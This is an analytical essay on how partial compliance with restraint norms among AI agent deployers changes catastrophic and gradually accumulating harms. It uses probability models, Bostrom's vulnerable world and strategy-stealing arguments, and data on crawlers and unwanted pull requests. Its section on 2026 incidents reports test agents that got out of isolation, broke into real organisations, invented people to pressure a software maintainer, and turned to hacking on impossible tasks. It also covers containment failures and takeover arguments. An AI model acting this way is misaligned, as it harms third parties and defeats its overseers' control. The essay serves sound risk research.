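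The error becomes serious when someone applies the average for all deployers to the defectors, because the people who break a safety norm are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose ten of the thousand deployers are reckless or malicious and carry a 5% risk each, while the other 990 carry 0.01% each (these figures are also invented). The average is 0.06%, and the overall risk if nobody complies is 46%.

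If 99% of deployers comply and the ten defectors are a random draw, the risk falls to about 0.6%. If the defectors are the ten dangerous deployers, it falls only to 40%. If only those ten comply, it falls to 9.4%, even though compliance is just 1%. Getting the ten dangerous deployers to comply would therefore reduce risk far more than getting everyone else to.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* considers the extreme case, in which one actor has a P of 1. That actor ends the civilization within the year, no matter how few or how cautious the others are. A norm that most people follow because it is easy to follow might not affect such an actor. Compliance rates are therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone has checked who the remaining defectors are.

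### One flaw in every agent

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption for AI agents. Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index rely on one of three model families, so a dangerous flaw in one family could show up in thousands of agents at once.

In the extreme case, either all or none of the defectors' agents have the flaw, with a 1% chance that all do. The risk is then 1% whether there are a thousand defectors or one, so compliance doesn't reduce it until the last defector complies. This matches the result from Hirshleifer's minimum, which is correct here because the failures always occur together.

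The shared flaw makes a catastrophe much less likely than a thousand independent chances would, even though q is the same. When defectors fail independently, about ten fail in a typical year. With the shared flaw, none fail in 99 years out of 100 and all thousand fail in the other, so the expected number per year is still ten. An expected number well above one then no longer means that catastrophe is nearly certain. The bad year may also be worse than a year with ten independent failures, since a thousand agents failing at once are harder to contain.

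A mixture of the two cases is more plausible. If a shared flaw has a 1% chance of affecting all the defectors at once, and each defector also adds an independent risk of 0.01%, the total risk is 10.4% with a thousand defectors, 5.8% with 500 and 1.1% with ten. Most of the risk falls steadily as compliance rises, but the 1% from the shared flaw remains until nobody defects. If the flaw also made limited-ambition agents ignore their limits, even universal compliance would not remove that 1%, and only repairing the model would.

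Uncertainty about q has a similar effect. Suppose q is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, and half of the deployers comply. The risk is 99.3% in the first case and 4.9% in the second, which averages to 52%. Using the average q of about 0.5% would instead give 92%. That figure is too high because it ignores that if q is high for one defector, it is high for all of them, just as if they shared a flaw. Forecasters should therefore rarely be as sure of catastrophe as the curve for a single value of q suggests.

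### A population that grows

At a constant compliance rate, the number of defectors grows in proportion to the number of deployers. With q at 1% and 99% compliance, a thousand deployers include ten defectors, and the risk is 9.6%. Ten thousand include a hundred defectors, and the risk is 63%. Compliance among the ten thousand would have to rise to 99.9% to keep the risk at 9.6%.

Growth may well push compliance the other way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists proliferation, the spread of powerful AI to many actors, including terrorists and rogue states, among the factors that worsen the dangers of advanced AI. Even systems that are useless as weapons can be dangerous to spread if they help with AI research, because more parties can then develop the most advanced AI and a coordinated pause becomes harder to arrange. This argument concerns developers, but it also applies to deployers.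 As agents become cheaper, N rises, and the new deployers include people no regulator or trade body has dealt with.

### Why somebody in a large group is likely to act

So far we have taken the number of defectors as given. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why a large group will rarely be free of defectors, even if every member means well.

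They consider N agents (people or institutions here, not AI systems), each of whom could take some step that would affect everyone. For a deployer, the step might be to give an agent an open-ended goal to search for new medicines. Each wants to go ahead only if the step would do more good than harm. Its true value is V*, but each sees only an estimate, V* plus a random error. Some errors are too high and some too low, and nobody is biased on average. If V* is negative, a given agent wrongly judges it positive with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The probability that at least one agent goes ahead is

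1 − (1 − p)^N

This has the same form as the risk curve, with p in place of q and the whole group in place of the defectors.

Bostrom and colleagues consider a step whose true value is −1, where agents' errors in estimating that value are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of misjudging the step as beneficial. The chance that at least one agent takes it is about 50% with four agents and 97% with 20. Among a thousand deployers, about 159 would go ahead. The true value would have to be about −3.9, so harmful that hardly anyone could misjudge the step, for the chance that any of the thousand takes it to fall to 5%.

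This can happen even when no one is selfish. A large group's average estimate of an action's value tends to be good, but here the outcome depends on the highest estimate. In 1859 many people in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and most saw no reason to. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two sent from England, expecting them to do little harm and give him some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

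In the unilateralist's curse, let p be the chance that a deployer defects and q the chance that a defection ends in catastrophe. Each deployer then has a probability pq of causing a catastrophe, and the risk from N deployers is 1 − (1 − pq)^N. With p at 16% and q at 1%, the risk from a thousand deployers is 80%. A norm that lowered p to 1% would reduce it to 9.5%. In practice, some deployers also defect for money, so a value of p that counts only well-intentioned defections is a lower limit.

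The unilateralist's curse can also prevent a norm from being created. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to cases where any one party can block something that needs everyone's agreement, such as a treaty that takes effect only when all signatories have ratified it. If 20 states each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, the chance that all 20 ratify it is only 36%. A restraint norm that bound no one until everyone agreed would face the same problem.

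Under their remedy, the principle of conformity, each agent should become less likely to act alone, until the group as a whole is no longer biased towards acting. Agents can share information and reasoning first, or require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. When true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, compared with 0 for a person deciding alone. Agents can also leave the decision to the group, for example by majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in mid-1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety together. The moratorium held until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. A restraint norm requires this kind of deference, since the deployer must keep to the limits even when convinced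 that an exception would do good.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the curse affects every group, since agents who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. That is correct, as the higher thresholds above show. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do the calculation, and a deployer who defects through carelessness or ignorance makes no estimate to correct. The objection holds for the most thoughtful deployers, who were probably not the main danger.

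*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a more basic objection, that acting alone has a good record. It draws on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that the principle of conformity might not have made history go better. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the successes of acting alone may be easier to remember than the failures. They add that people in past centuries may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case a push towards acting alone would have brought them closer to the right level of deference.

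The historical objection seems strong against conformity as a general rule for science and politics, but much weaker against a norm for agents that could cause a catastrophe. A society can tolerate many failed mavericks for the sake of a few who turn out to be right, as long as it survives the failures.

### What a delay is worth

The risks so far are for a single period. If q is a constant yearly chance, the risk from D defectors over y years is 1 − (1 − q)^(Dy). For a given q, this depends only on the product of defectors and years. With q at 1%, ten defectors over ten years carry the same 63% risk as 100 defectors over one year.

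The expected wait for a catastrophe is about 1/(Dq) years, or ten years with ten defectors at 1% and twenty with five. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* shows that the true average is slightly lower, here 9.95 and 19.9 years. A few very long waits pull the average above the typical wait. With ten defectors, the chance of a catastrophe passes 5% after about six months and reaches 50% after 6.9 years. With five, these times double to about one year and 13.8 years.

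Partial compliance can delay a catastrophe without preventing it. Going from ten defectors to five lowers the risk over a century only from 99.996% to 99.3%, but it doubles the expected time before the catastrophe happens.

If each defector becomes less dangerous, the expected time before a catastrophe grows in the same proportion. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* models how long civilizations remain detectable from other stars before a nuclear war silences them. In its main figures, every full-scale nuclear exchange silences a civilization. If only half did, the median survival time would roughly double. The equivalent for AI agents would be stopping half of the incidents that would otherwise become catastrophes.

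A delay helps most when something is likely to remove the danger in the meantime, such as a reliable way to verify that a maximizing agent is safe. If the remedy is ten years away, the chance of reaching it without a catastrophe is 37% with ten defectors and 61% with five. If it is one year away, the chances are 90% and 95%, because there is little time for a catastrophe to occur. If it is 50 years away, they are 0.7% and 8%, so the catastrophe will probably come first either way. In this example, halving the number of defectors helps most when the remedy is about 14 years away, raising the chance by 25 percentage points.

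Even without a remedy, people live through the extra years, which is worth a good deal if restraint requires little sacrifice. But the delay is this long only if the hazard stays constant. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI risks are not one-shot. People may prevent a catastrophic misuse for some time and suffer it later because AI systems, related technologies, institutions or the people involved have changed.

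If the number of defectors doubles every year, a group that starts with ten accumulates 70 defector-years in three years, and its risk is 51% instead of the 26% it would face if the number stayed at ten. Starting with five instead of ten then adds only about a year, the time it takes five to become ten, rather than doubling the wait. The effect would be the same if q doubled every year as agents became more capable. With such growth, a one-time improvement in compliance is worth having only if people can use that year to make agents safer or to bring in more deployers before the number of defectors doubles again.

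## Could one unrestrained agent cause a catastrophe?

The compliance that safety requires depends heavily on q, the danger from a single defector, and every value of q so far was invented. A better estimate needs some account of how one deployer could do so much damage. The argument that one could has four premises:

1. An agent can become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. Its open-ended goal leads it to use that capability in a harmful way.
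3. Nobody stops it in time.
4. Nobody can undo the damage.

If a shop owner told an agent to "earn as much as possible", the agent would cause a catastrophe only if it gained abilities far beyond running a shop, found that some enormous harm helped it earn, got past banks, police and other people's AI systems, and did damage that nobody could repair.

This makes q the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises. If all four rise from 10% to 50%, q rises from 0.01% to 6.25%, a 625-fold increase. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree widely about whether partial compliance is any use. The four probabilities also tend to rise together, because a more capable agent is harder to stop and can do damage that is harder to repair.

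### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument that a few individuals could bring down a civilization is about technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

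Bostrom's main example is the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard thought of in 1933. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Governments could have closed physics departments, but scientists elsewhere would have rediscovered the secret. Even after a ban on glass, broken pieces would have lain around for years. Sooner or later, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

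Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million fits this description and that no punishment would deter them. That would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. At a rate of one in a million, a random group of a thousand deployers would probably include none of them, while a group of ten million would include about ten.

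Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilization will eventually reach capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people and states have a wide range of motives. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

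He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table extends them to AI agents.

| Type | Why devastation is likely | Bostrom's illustration | Possible case with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | A malicious deployer uses an agent to kill on a large scale |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | States deploy risky agents because they fear that rivals will do so first |
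| 2b | A great many actors have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | Much worse global warming | Millions of deployers profit from slightly harmful agents |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet | Agents that everyone believes to be safe share a dangerous flaw |

A maximizing agent does not fit neatly into Type 1, where the danger comes from the rare people who want destruction. If the argument about open-ended goals is right, a deployer who only wants a higher income could accidentally supply the destructive motive, and careless people are far more common than one in a million.

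In the easy-nukes world, hundreds of people each destroy a city, and together they devastate civilization. No single person could do that, so even this world does not follow the weakest-link rule. Bostrom contrasts it with a world in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small bomb. Most cities might escape destruction in that world, so it might not count as vulnerable. But if the same five people could spend the year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilization would probably last only a few years. The germ is the weakest-link case, since one group is enough. Someone can therefore accept the vulnerable world hypothesis without accepting that one defector could devastate civilization.

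Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers (the "apocalyptic residual") might cut the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next dangerous technology will be. A technology that lets each user kill a million people may be about as likely as one that lets each user kill ten million, a hundred million or everyone.

Suppose there are 8,000 such people and that the number needed to devastate civilization could be anything from one to 8,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. With all 8,000, devastation is certain. Halving their number to 4,000 lowers the probability only to ln 4,000 / ln 8,000, or 92%. With 80 it is still 49%, so removing 99% of the destroyers only about halves the risk. When q was small, compliance reduced risk much more on the earlier risk curve, because that curve treated each defector's danger as known.

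The hypothesis also depends on assumptions about defence. A period of vulnerability ends when people can affordably prevent the damage, and the easy-nukes story assumes that they can't. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also thinks that a state that made full use of today's surveillance technology could plausibly handle a considerable part of the Type 1 cases. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with AI checking the recordings for suspicious activity. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

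### "Everyone dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a much stronger claim about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, every person on Earth will die.

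They start from the fact that developers grow AI models through training rather than designing them piece by piece. They argue that the resulting system will have goals nobody chose, and that it could further almost any goal by taking the resources people need to live. People would then lose the contest, though nobody could say in advance exactly how, just as a beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win.

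On this view, all four premises hold almost automatically once a superintelligence exists, and q is close to 1 for whoever builds it. The claim about defence is that nothing weaker than the superintelligence could stop it, and that a second superintelligence would not help because developers would have built it by the same methods, with the same fault.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a restraint norm for deployers would be nearly useless against a superintelligent system. The owner could tell it to stop after finishing a task, but its real aims would come from its training. They therefore want an international halt to development. Their argument is much less informative about agents that are not superintelligent. It also depends on the dangerous system being far more capable than everything else. If many AI systems improve gradually and at a similar pace, and at least some of them do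 what people want, the defenders will have capable AI too.

### Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked out the more hopeful possibility in his 2019 essay *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals people don't share) could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could use an equivalent one. They could then decide later what to do with that influence.

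Suppose that an unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources, and the other 99% is split equally among 99 groups of people, each with an equally capable AI that does what the group wants. Each group can use the same strategies as the unaligned AI to gain influence. By symmetry, each should expect to end up with as much influence as the unaligned AI, so people keep about 99% of the total. A defector who runs the unaligned AI therefore reduces people's influence by about 1%, as with a summation good.

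The symmetry fails if making an AI do what people want also makes it slower or weaker. If the unaligned AI's resources grow by 10% a year and everyone else's by 8%, its share rises from 1% to 2.5% after 50 years and to 28% after 200.

People may also care less about the long run than the AI does. If they invest only a tenth of their resources in future influence and the AI invests everything, the AI's share rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano accepts that an AI could gain an advantage this way, but he expects it to be a one-time gain that leaves the basic dynamics unchanged. He is also concerned that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

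Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, argues that people will often fail to recognise a complex or subtle strategy. Unlike an unaligned AI, one that defers to its user will inherit the user's mistakes. Christiano replied that the deployed AI could learn which resources are valuable from an even smarter AI, so the user would not have to understand every move. This answer is reasonable if people let their agents gather resources for reasons they cannot understand themselves.

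Christiano's strategy-stealing argument depends on the 99% copying the strategies of the few who refuse restraint, which they can't do if they all run limited-ambition agents. An agent that earns $5,000 by Friday and stops, for example, is not copying a rival that accumulates money without end. Greater reliance on restraint therefore makes strategy-stealing a less reliable way to contain those who refuse.

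### When destroying is easier than protecting

The symmetry argument also assumes that total influence is fixed, so that one party's loss is another's gain. This assumption doesn't hold for destruction. If one group releases a deadly germ, it doesn't help that the other 99 could have released one too.

A simple model shows how much depends on the cost of defence. An attacker has 1 unit of resources and the defenders have 99. There are m vital sites, and losing any one of them is a catastrophe. Each unit spent on defending a site stops k units of attack there. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread their resources evenly and can stop 99k/m units at each site. The attacker puts everything into one site and succeeds if

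m > 99k

If a unit of defence stops one unit of attack, an attacker with 1% of the resources wins once the defenders have 100 or more sites to protect. If a unit of defence stops ten, the attacker wins once there are 991 or more. When the defenders know the target in advance, they can concentrate all 99 units there, and the attacker loses unless defence is extremely inefficient. An unnoticed attacker therefore has a large advantage, and threats of retaliation don't work against someone nobody can identify.

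The values of m and k vary greatly between harms. One software fix can protect every computer that installs it, so defence takes few resources. A disease can enter through any of billions of people, and protecting one of them may do little for the rest. Bostrom's germ and Christiano's 99% are therefore compatible. Even if defenders would probably win a contest over wealth or computing power, people could still be exposed to a weapon that needs to work only once.

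The assumption is also only about who shapes the long-run future, but an AI that never gained more than 1% of the world's influence could still kill 100 million people.

### What agents did in 2026

In the second half of 2026, several AI developers and testers disclosed that their agents had attacked real organisations during tests. The largest known case began in July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what followed on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

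OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

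More cases came to light in the autumn. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected, and that Google and Meta had also acknowledged incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), India's cybersecurity agency said in October that models under test had entered Indian firms' live systems and read confidential records. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, but gives no source for that figure.

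The agents were clearly capable of local harm. They often needed little skill, because Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and other basic openings. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the OpenAI case together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. One defector may therefore control hundreds of cooperating agents, so a q based on a single agent's abilities could be far too low.

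An agent that can break into a company is still far from being able to kill 100 million people. METR's Frontier Risk Report for early 2026 assessed the best internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of METR's report, METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust against serious efforts to shut them down. METR made that assessment before the summer's incidents.

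### Did open-ended goals cause the incidents?

These cases only indirectly support the premise about motive, because the tests at Anthropic and AISI set tasks with an end. The agent was finished once it found a hidden piece of data. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI concluded that its agent was acting to complete the task. This is the same problem as with the shop agent that raises its $5,000 by fraud.

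The agents also had mistaken or unclear information about what was real. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration made this untrue. One model recognised that its target was a real company and continued. Another noticed signs that it was on the open internet but concluded that it was not. The newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases that it did not set up as a comparison.

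The instructions in Anthropic's tests didn't limit where the models could look for the data, and Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted systems would probably have prevented the incidents. AISI likewise hadn't told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. A restraint norm that limits only how much an agent should achieve would have changed little in either case. A norm that also limits where and how it may act would have been more likely to work, provided the agents obeyed it.

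Agents seem more likely to break rules when a task is difficult or impossible. Some of the AISI agents that broke rules wrongly believed that no permitted solution existed, but others had the proper instructions. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, told ITPro that the risk rises dramatically when someone gives an agent a long task with hard-to-achieve goals and leaves it unsupervised.

The closest case to an open-ended instruction appeared in October. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents run by another company, Trajectory Labs, probed the research organisation's site and impersonated its staff. They accessed no private data. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand Russian account, says that Trajectory Labs had deliberately set the agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them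 never to stop. If that is accurate, the agents turned to hacking although nobody had asked them to. The instruction to persist may have pushed them towards it, but so may the impossible task, and the experiment had no comparison group to separate the two effects.

### Could anyone have stopped them?

Defenders were slow to notice the agents but fairly quick to deal with them once they had. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but it did not find them until late July. Neither the two organisations it managed to reach nor any of the Indian firms had detected anything. At AISI, the activity began on 25 July and was exposed on 28 July by an alert about unusual network traffic. Staff then contained it within about an hour.

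These delays support the premise that nobody would stop a dangerous agent early enough, since an agent that goes unnoticed for three months has a lot of time to act. But these agents were not trying to stay in the systems they had entered or to survive a shutdown, and ending the test run stopped them. An agent that had copied itself elsewhere would be harder to stop, though METR judged that early 2026 models could not yet do this robustly. This safety margin may not last. AISI says that in several cases success or failure depended on a watchful person rather than a technical barrier, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

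The evidence is weakest for irreversible damage. In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, the model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. An organisation cannot make stolen records secret again, but it can change its passwords, rebuild its systems and carry on. None of the disclosed incidents came close to Bostrom's threshold or to 100 million deaths. Damage from many small breaches could still accumulate and wear down the systems people depend on, but it would come from many agents and so would not support the claim about one.

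By the end of the year, there was also evidence from agents that attackers had deployed on purpose. In November, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) described reports that someone had breached an unclassified US intelligence network using ARTEX, an AI-driven attack system that the FBI had warned about. The article found no sign that the month's many other government outages were part of a coordinated attack. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent looking for cloud credentials, but that related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies.

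India's cybersecurity agency separately found criminals using freely available AI tools to make money. Attacks that used to take days from first entry to final damage now took hours, and victims who cleaned up badly suffered a deeper attack within days. These deployers chose to defect from restraint norms. They attacked more often than before, but each attack still did limited harm, and Perplexity's defences worked.

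### Why 10 in 122 is not an estimate of q

AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of runs. If every run had that chance independently, the probability that 50 runs would include at least one with such an action would be

1 − (112/122)^50 ≈ 98.6%

At that rate, anyone who runs many agents is almost certain to see unsanctioned behaviour. At Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, the same calculation gives a probability of only 0.2% for 50 runs, and it would take about 16,000 runs to reach a 50% chance.

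The two rates differ by a factor of about 1,900, partly because the organisations counted different things. AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful breaches. AISI also deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have obtained it. The rate also depends on the model. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the five other models in none of 44.

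AISI's runs were not independent either. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Another 50 runs might include no such agent, so 98.6% is probably too high even for a repeat of the same test.

None of these figures is a value of q, because an unsanctioned action is not a catastrophe. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests led to no known harm. AISI had also switched off the filters developers normally use to block hacking and given the agents hacking tasks, and it says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. AISI's rate is also per run, while q covers a period such as a year. A deployer who starts a hundred runs a day would give its agents about 36,500 chances a year to take an unsanctioned action.

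To estimate the risk of catastrophe from unsanctioned actions, we would need to know how likely each one is to end in catastrophe. AISI observed 19 such actions and no catastrophes. Even if we treat the 19 as independent, that result rules out only probabilities above about 15% per action at the 95% confidence level, so the sample is too small to distinguish a negligible danger from a very serious one.

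The absence of a catastrophe in ordinary use is slightly more informative. If the McKinsey survey's 1,200 or so companies that were trying out agents had all run unrestrained ones independently for a year without a catastrophe, a q above 0.25% would be unlikely. Many of these companies presumably gave their agents only limited tasks, which weakens the bound, but counting the many deployers outside the survey would tighten it.

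But even if q were only 0.25%, keeping the yearly risk from a thousand deployers below 5% would require 98% of them to comply, leaving at most 20 defectors. The bound also applies only to the agents those companies were running. If q depends mainly on capability, a safe year with one generation of agents is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

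## Which harms from AI agents add up gradually?

An agent that could never cause a catastrophe can still waste a few minutes of someone's time, and a million such agents can waste millions of minutes. This harm doesn't depend on any agent having unusual abilities or on anyone failing to stop it. The extreme case is Bostrom's Type 2b vulnerability, in which many actors each do slight damage.

Suppose the shop owner's agent, in trying to earn as much as possible, sends 200 unwanted emails a day. If a thousand deployers run agents like this, people receive 200,000 unwanted emails a day. In general, if A unrestrained agents each do harm h, the total harm is

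H = h × A

If N deployers run one agent each and a share c of them comply, A is N(1 − c). Halving the number of defectors halves the harm, whoever the remaining defectors are. Each deployer who complies removes the same 200 emails, whether they are the first to comply or the last. Early compliers therefore don't need assurance that others will follow, although other people get nearly all of the benefit.

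In the model, all agents do equal harm, the remaining defectors don't expand, and one agent's harm doesn't depend on how many others there are. Each of these assumptions fails to some extent in practice.

### Crawlers on Wikipedia

Crawlers are programs that download web pages automatically, often to collect training data for AI models. Most are simpler than AI agents, but agents that browse the web put the same kind of load on websites. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by Wikipedia volunteers, reprinted an account by staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The staff reported that total bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated collection for AI models. Each download uses some bandwidth regardless of who else is downloading, so this part of the harm is close to the sum of what each download adds.

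The resources needed to serve each request vary much more. Bots made about 35% of pageviews but 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia* (2025). For each pageview, a bot therefore generated about 3.4 times as much of this traffic as a human reader. According to Wikimedia's measurement slides, this is because its caching centres keep copies of popular pages and can often answer human requests themselves. Crawlers request pages regardless of popularity, so their requests more often reach the main data centres.

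Halving the number of bot requests would halve the cost of serving them only if the remaining requests were for the same mix of pages. A norm that kept crawlers away from rarely read pages could cut costs by a larger percentage than it cut traffic.

### Unwanted code

Open-source software depends on volunteers in a similar way. An outsider who wants to change a project's code submits a pull request, and a maintainer reviews it and decides whether to accept it. AI tools have made pull requests much quicker to write, but reviewing one still takes a person about as long as before, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Developers on GitHub, the main platform for such projects, merged about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million by mid-2026. These figures include work by both people and agents, so they don't show how much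 of the growth is due to AI.

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted unwanted pull requests more directly. They searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests whose titles or labels used terms such as "slop" or "AI spam", and removed false matches by hand. That left 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 authors in 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May, and was 335 in July.

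This is probably a large undercount, because it misses bad requests that maintainers close without labeling. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, respondents estimated that about one in four pull requests was low quality or AI-generated, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). But that estimate may be too high, since it relies on impressions and includes good AI-generated code. Some of the growth that Raskin and colleagues found may also come from more projects adopting the labels. Fourteen projects appeared in the data for the first time in May, the month of the peak.

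The time maintainers spend reading these requests adds up, so a project that receives half as many unwanted requests saves about half of that time. The harm per request may be somewhat higher for AI-generated code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

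Other effects are less proportional. Maintainers of large projects told the Linux Foundation that they now worry more about burnout than code quality, and a maintainer who quits stops reviewing good requests too. Rahman and colleagues also describe a study of 294 projects, which estimated that one-time contributors' success rate was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. If maintainers have become warier of strangers, newcomers who wrote their own code are harmed too.

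The harm per request can also fall. In 2025, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that worthless AI-generated security reports were overwhelming the project. By April 2026, according to Help Net Security, he said that the worthless reports had stopped and that curl was receiving more and more good ones, almost all written with AI's help. The harm per report fell although AI use did not, so counting agents would have been a poor way to measure the harm.

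### Activity matters more than headcount

As in the earlier examples with single runs, high compliance among deployers can hide a lot of unrestrained activity. Suppose 4,000 shops each run one unrestrained agent and one company runs 5,000. If all the shops comply with the norm and the company doesn't, 99.98% of deployers comply, but harm falls by only 44%. The proportional rule still holds if compliance is measured as the share of harmful activity that stops.

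In Raskin and colleagues' data, 1,074 authors opened 1,786 unwanted pull requests. The median author opened one, so the least active 537 authors opened 537 requests. If only that half had stopped, the number of requests would have fallen by 30%. If only the other half had stopped, it would have fallen by 70%. If a random half had stopped, it would have fallen by about 50% on average. The busiest author alone opened 52 requests.

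Even this is more equal than ordinary open-source work. An older study that Rahman and colleagues cite found that casual contributors were 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the changes. If harmful agent use were that concentrated, persuading the casual half to comply would prevent almost none of it.

The heaviest contributors to additive harms are much easier to identify than the deployers who might cause a catastrophe. A website can count how many pages each crawler downloads, but a regulator usually can't tell in advance which deployer would release a deadly germ. A norm for additive harms could therefore start with the heaviest users and still get most of the benefit.

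### When defectors take over the work

Leakage is the share of the activity given up by compliant deployers that defectors take over. A customer who wants a million marketing emails may simply hire another firm when the first one declines. If compliant deployers give up a share s of all harmful activity and leakage is ℓ, harm falls by

s × (1 − ℓ)

Suppose half of the deployers comply, all deployers are the same size and leakage is 40%. Compliance removes 50% of the harmful activity, but defectors take over 40% of that, or 20% of the original total. Harm therefore falls by 30% instead of 50%. With leakage of 100%, defectors take over all of the removed activity and harm does not fall.

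Leakage can make a norm harmful if defectors are more careless than the deployers they replace. Suppose defectors pick up 60% of the work the compliant half gave up, and this work does twice as much harm when they do it. The compliant half's 50% of the original harm disappears, but the defectors add 60% (0.6 × 50% × 2), so total harm rises by 10%.

How much leakage occurs depends on why people do the activity. Someone who sends careless pull requests to build a reputation doesn't send more because a stranger has stopped. But firms that compete for the same customers often expand when a rival withdraws, and a firm that uses agents can run more copies of them without hiring and training staff.

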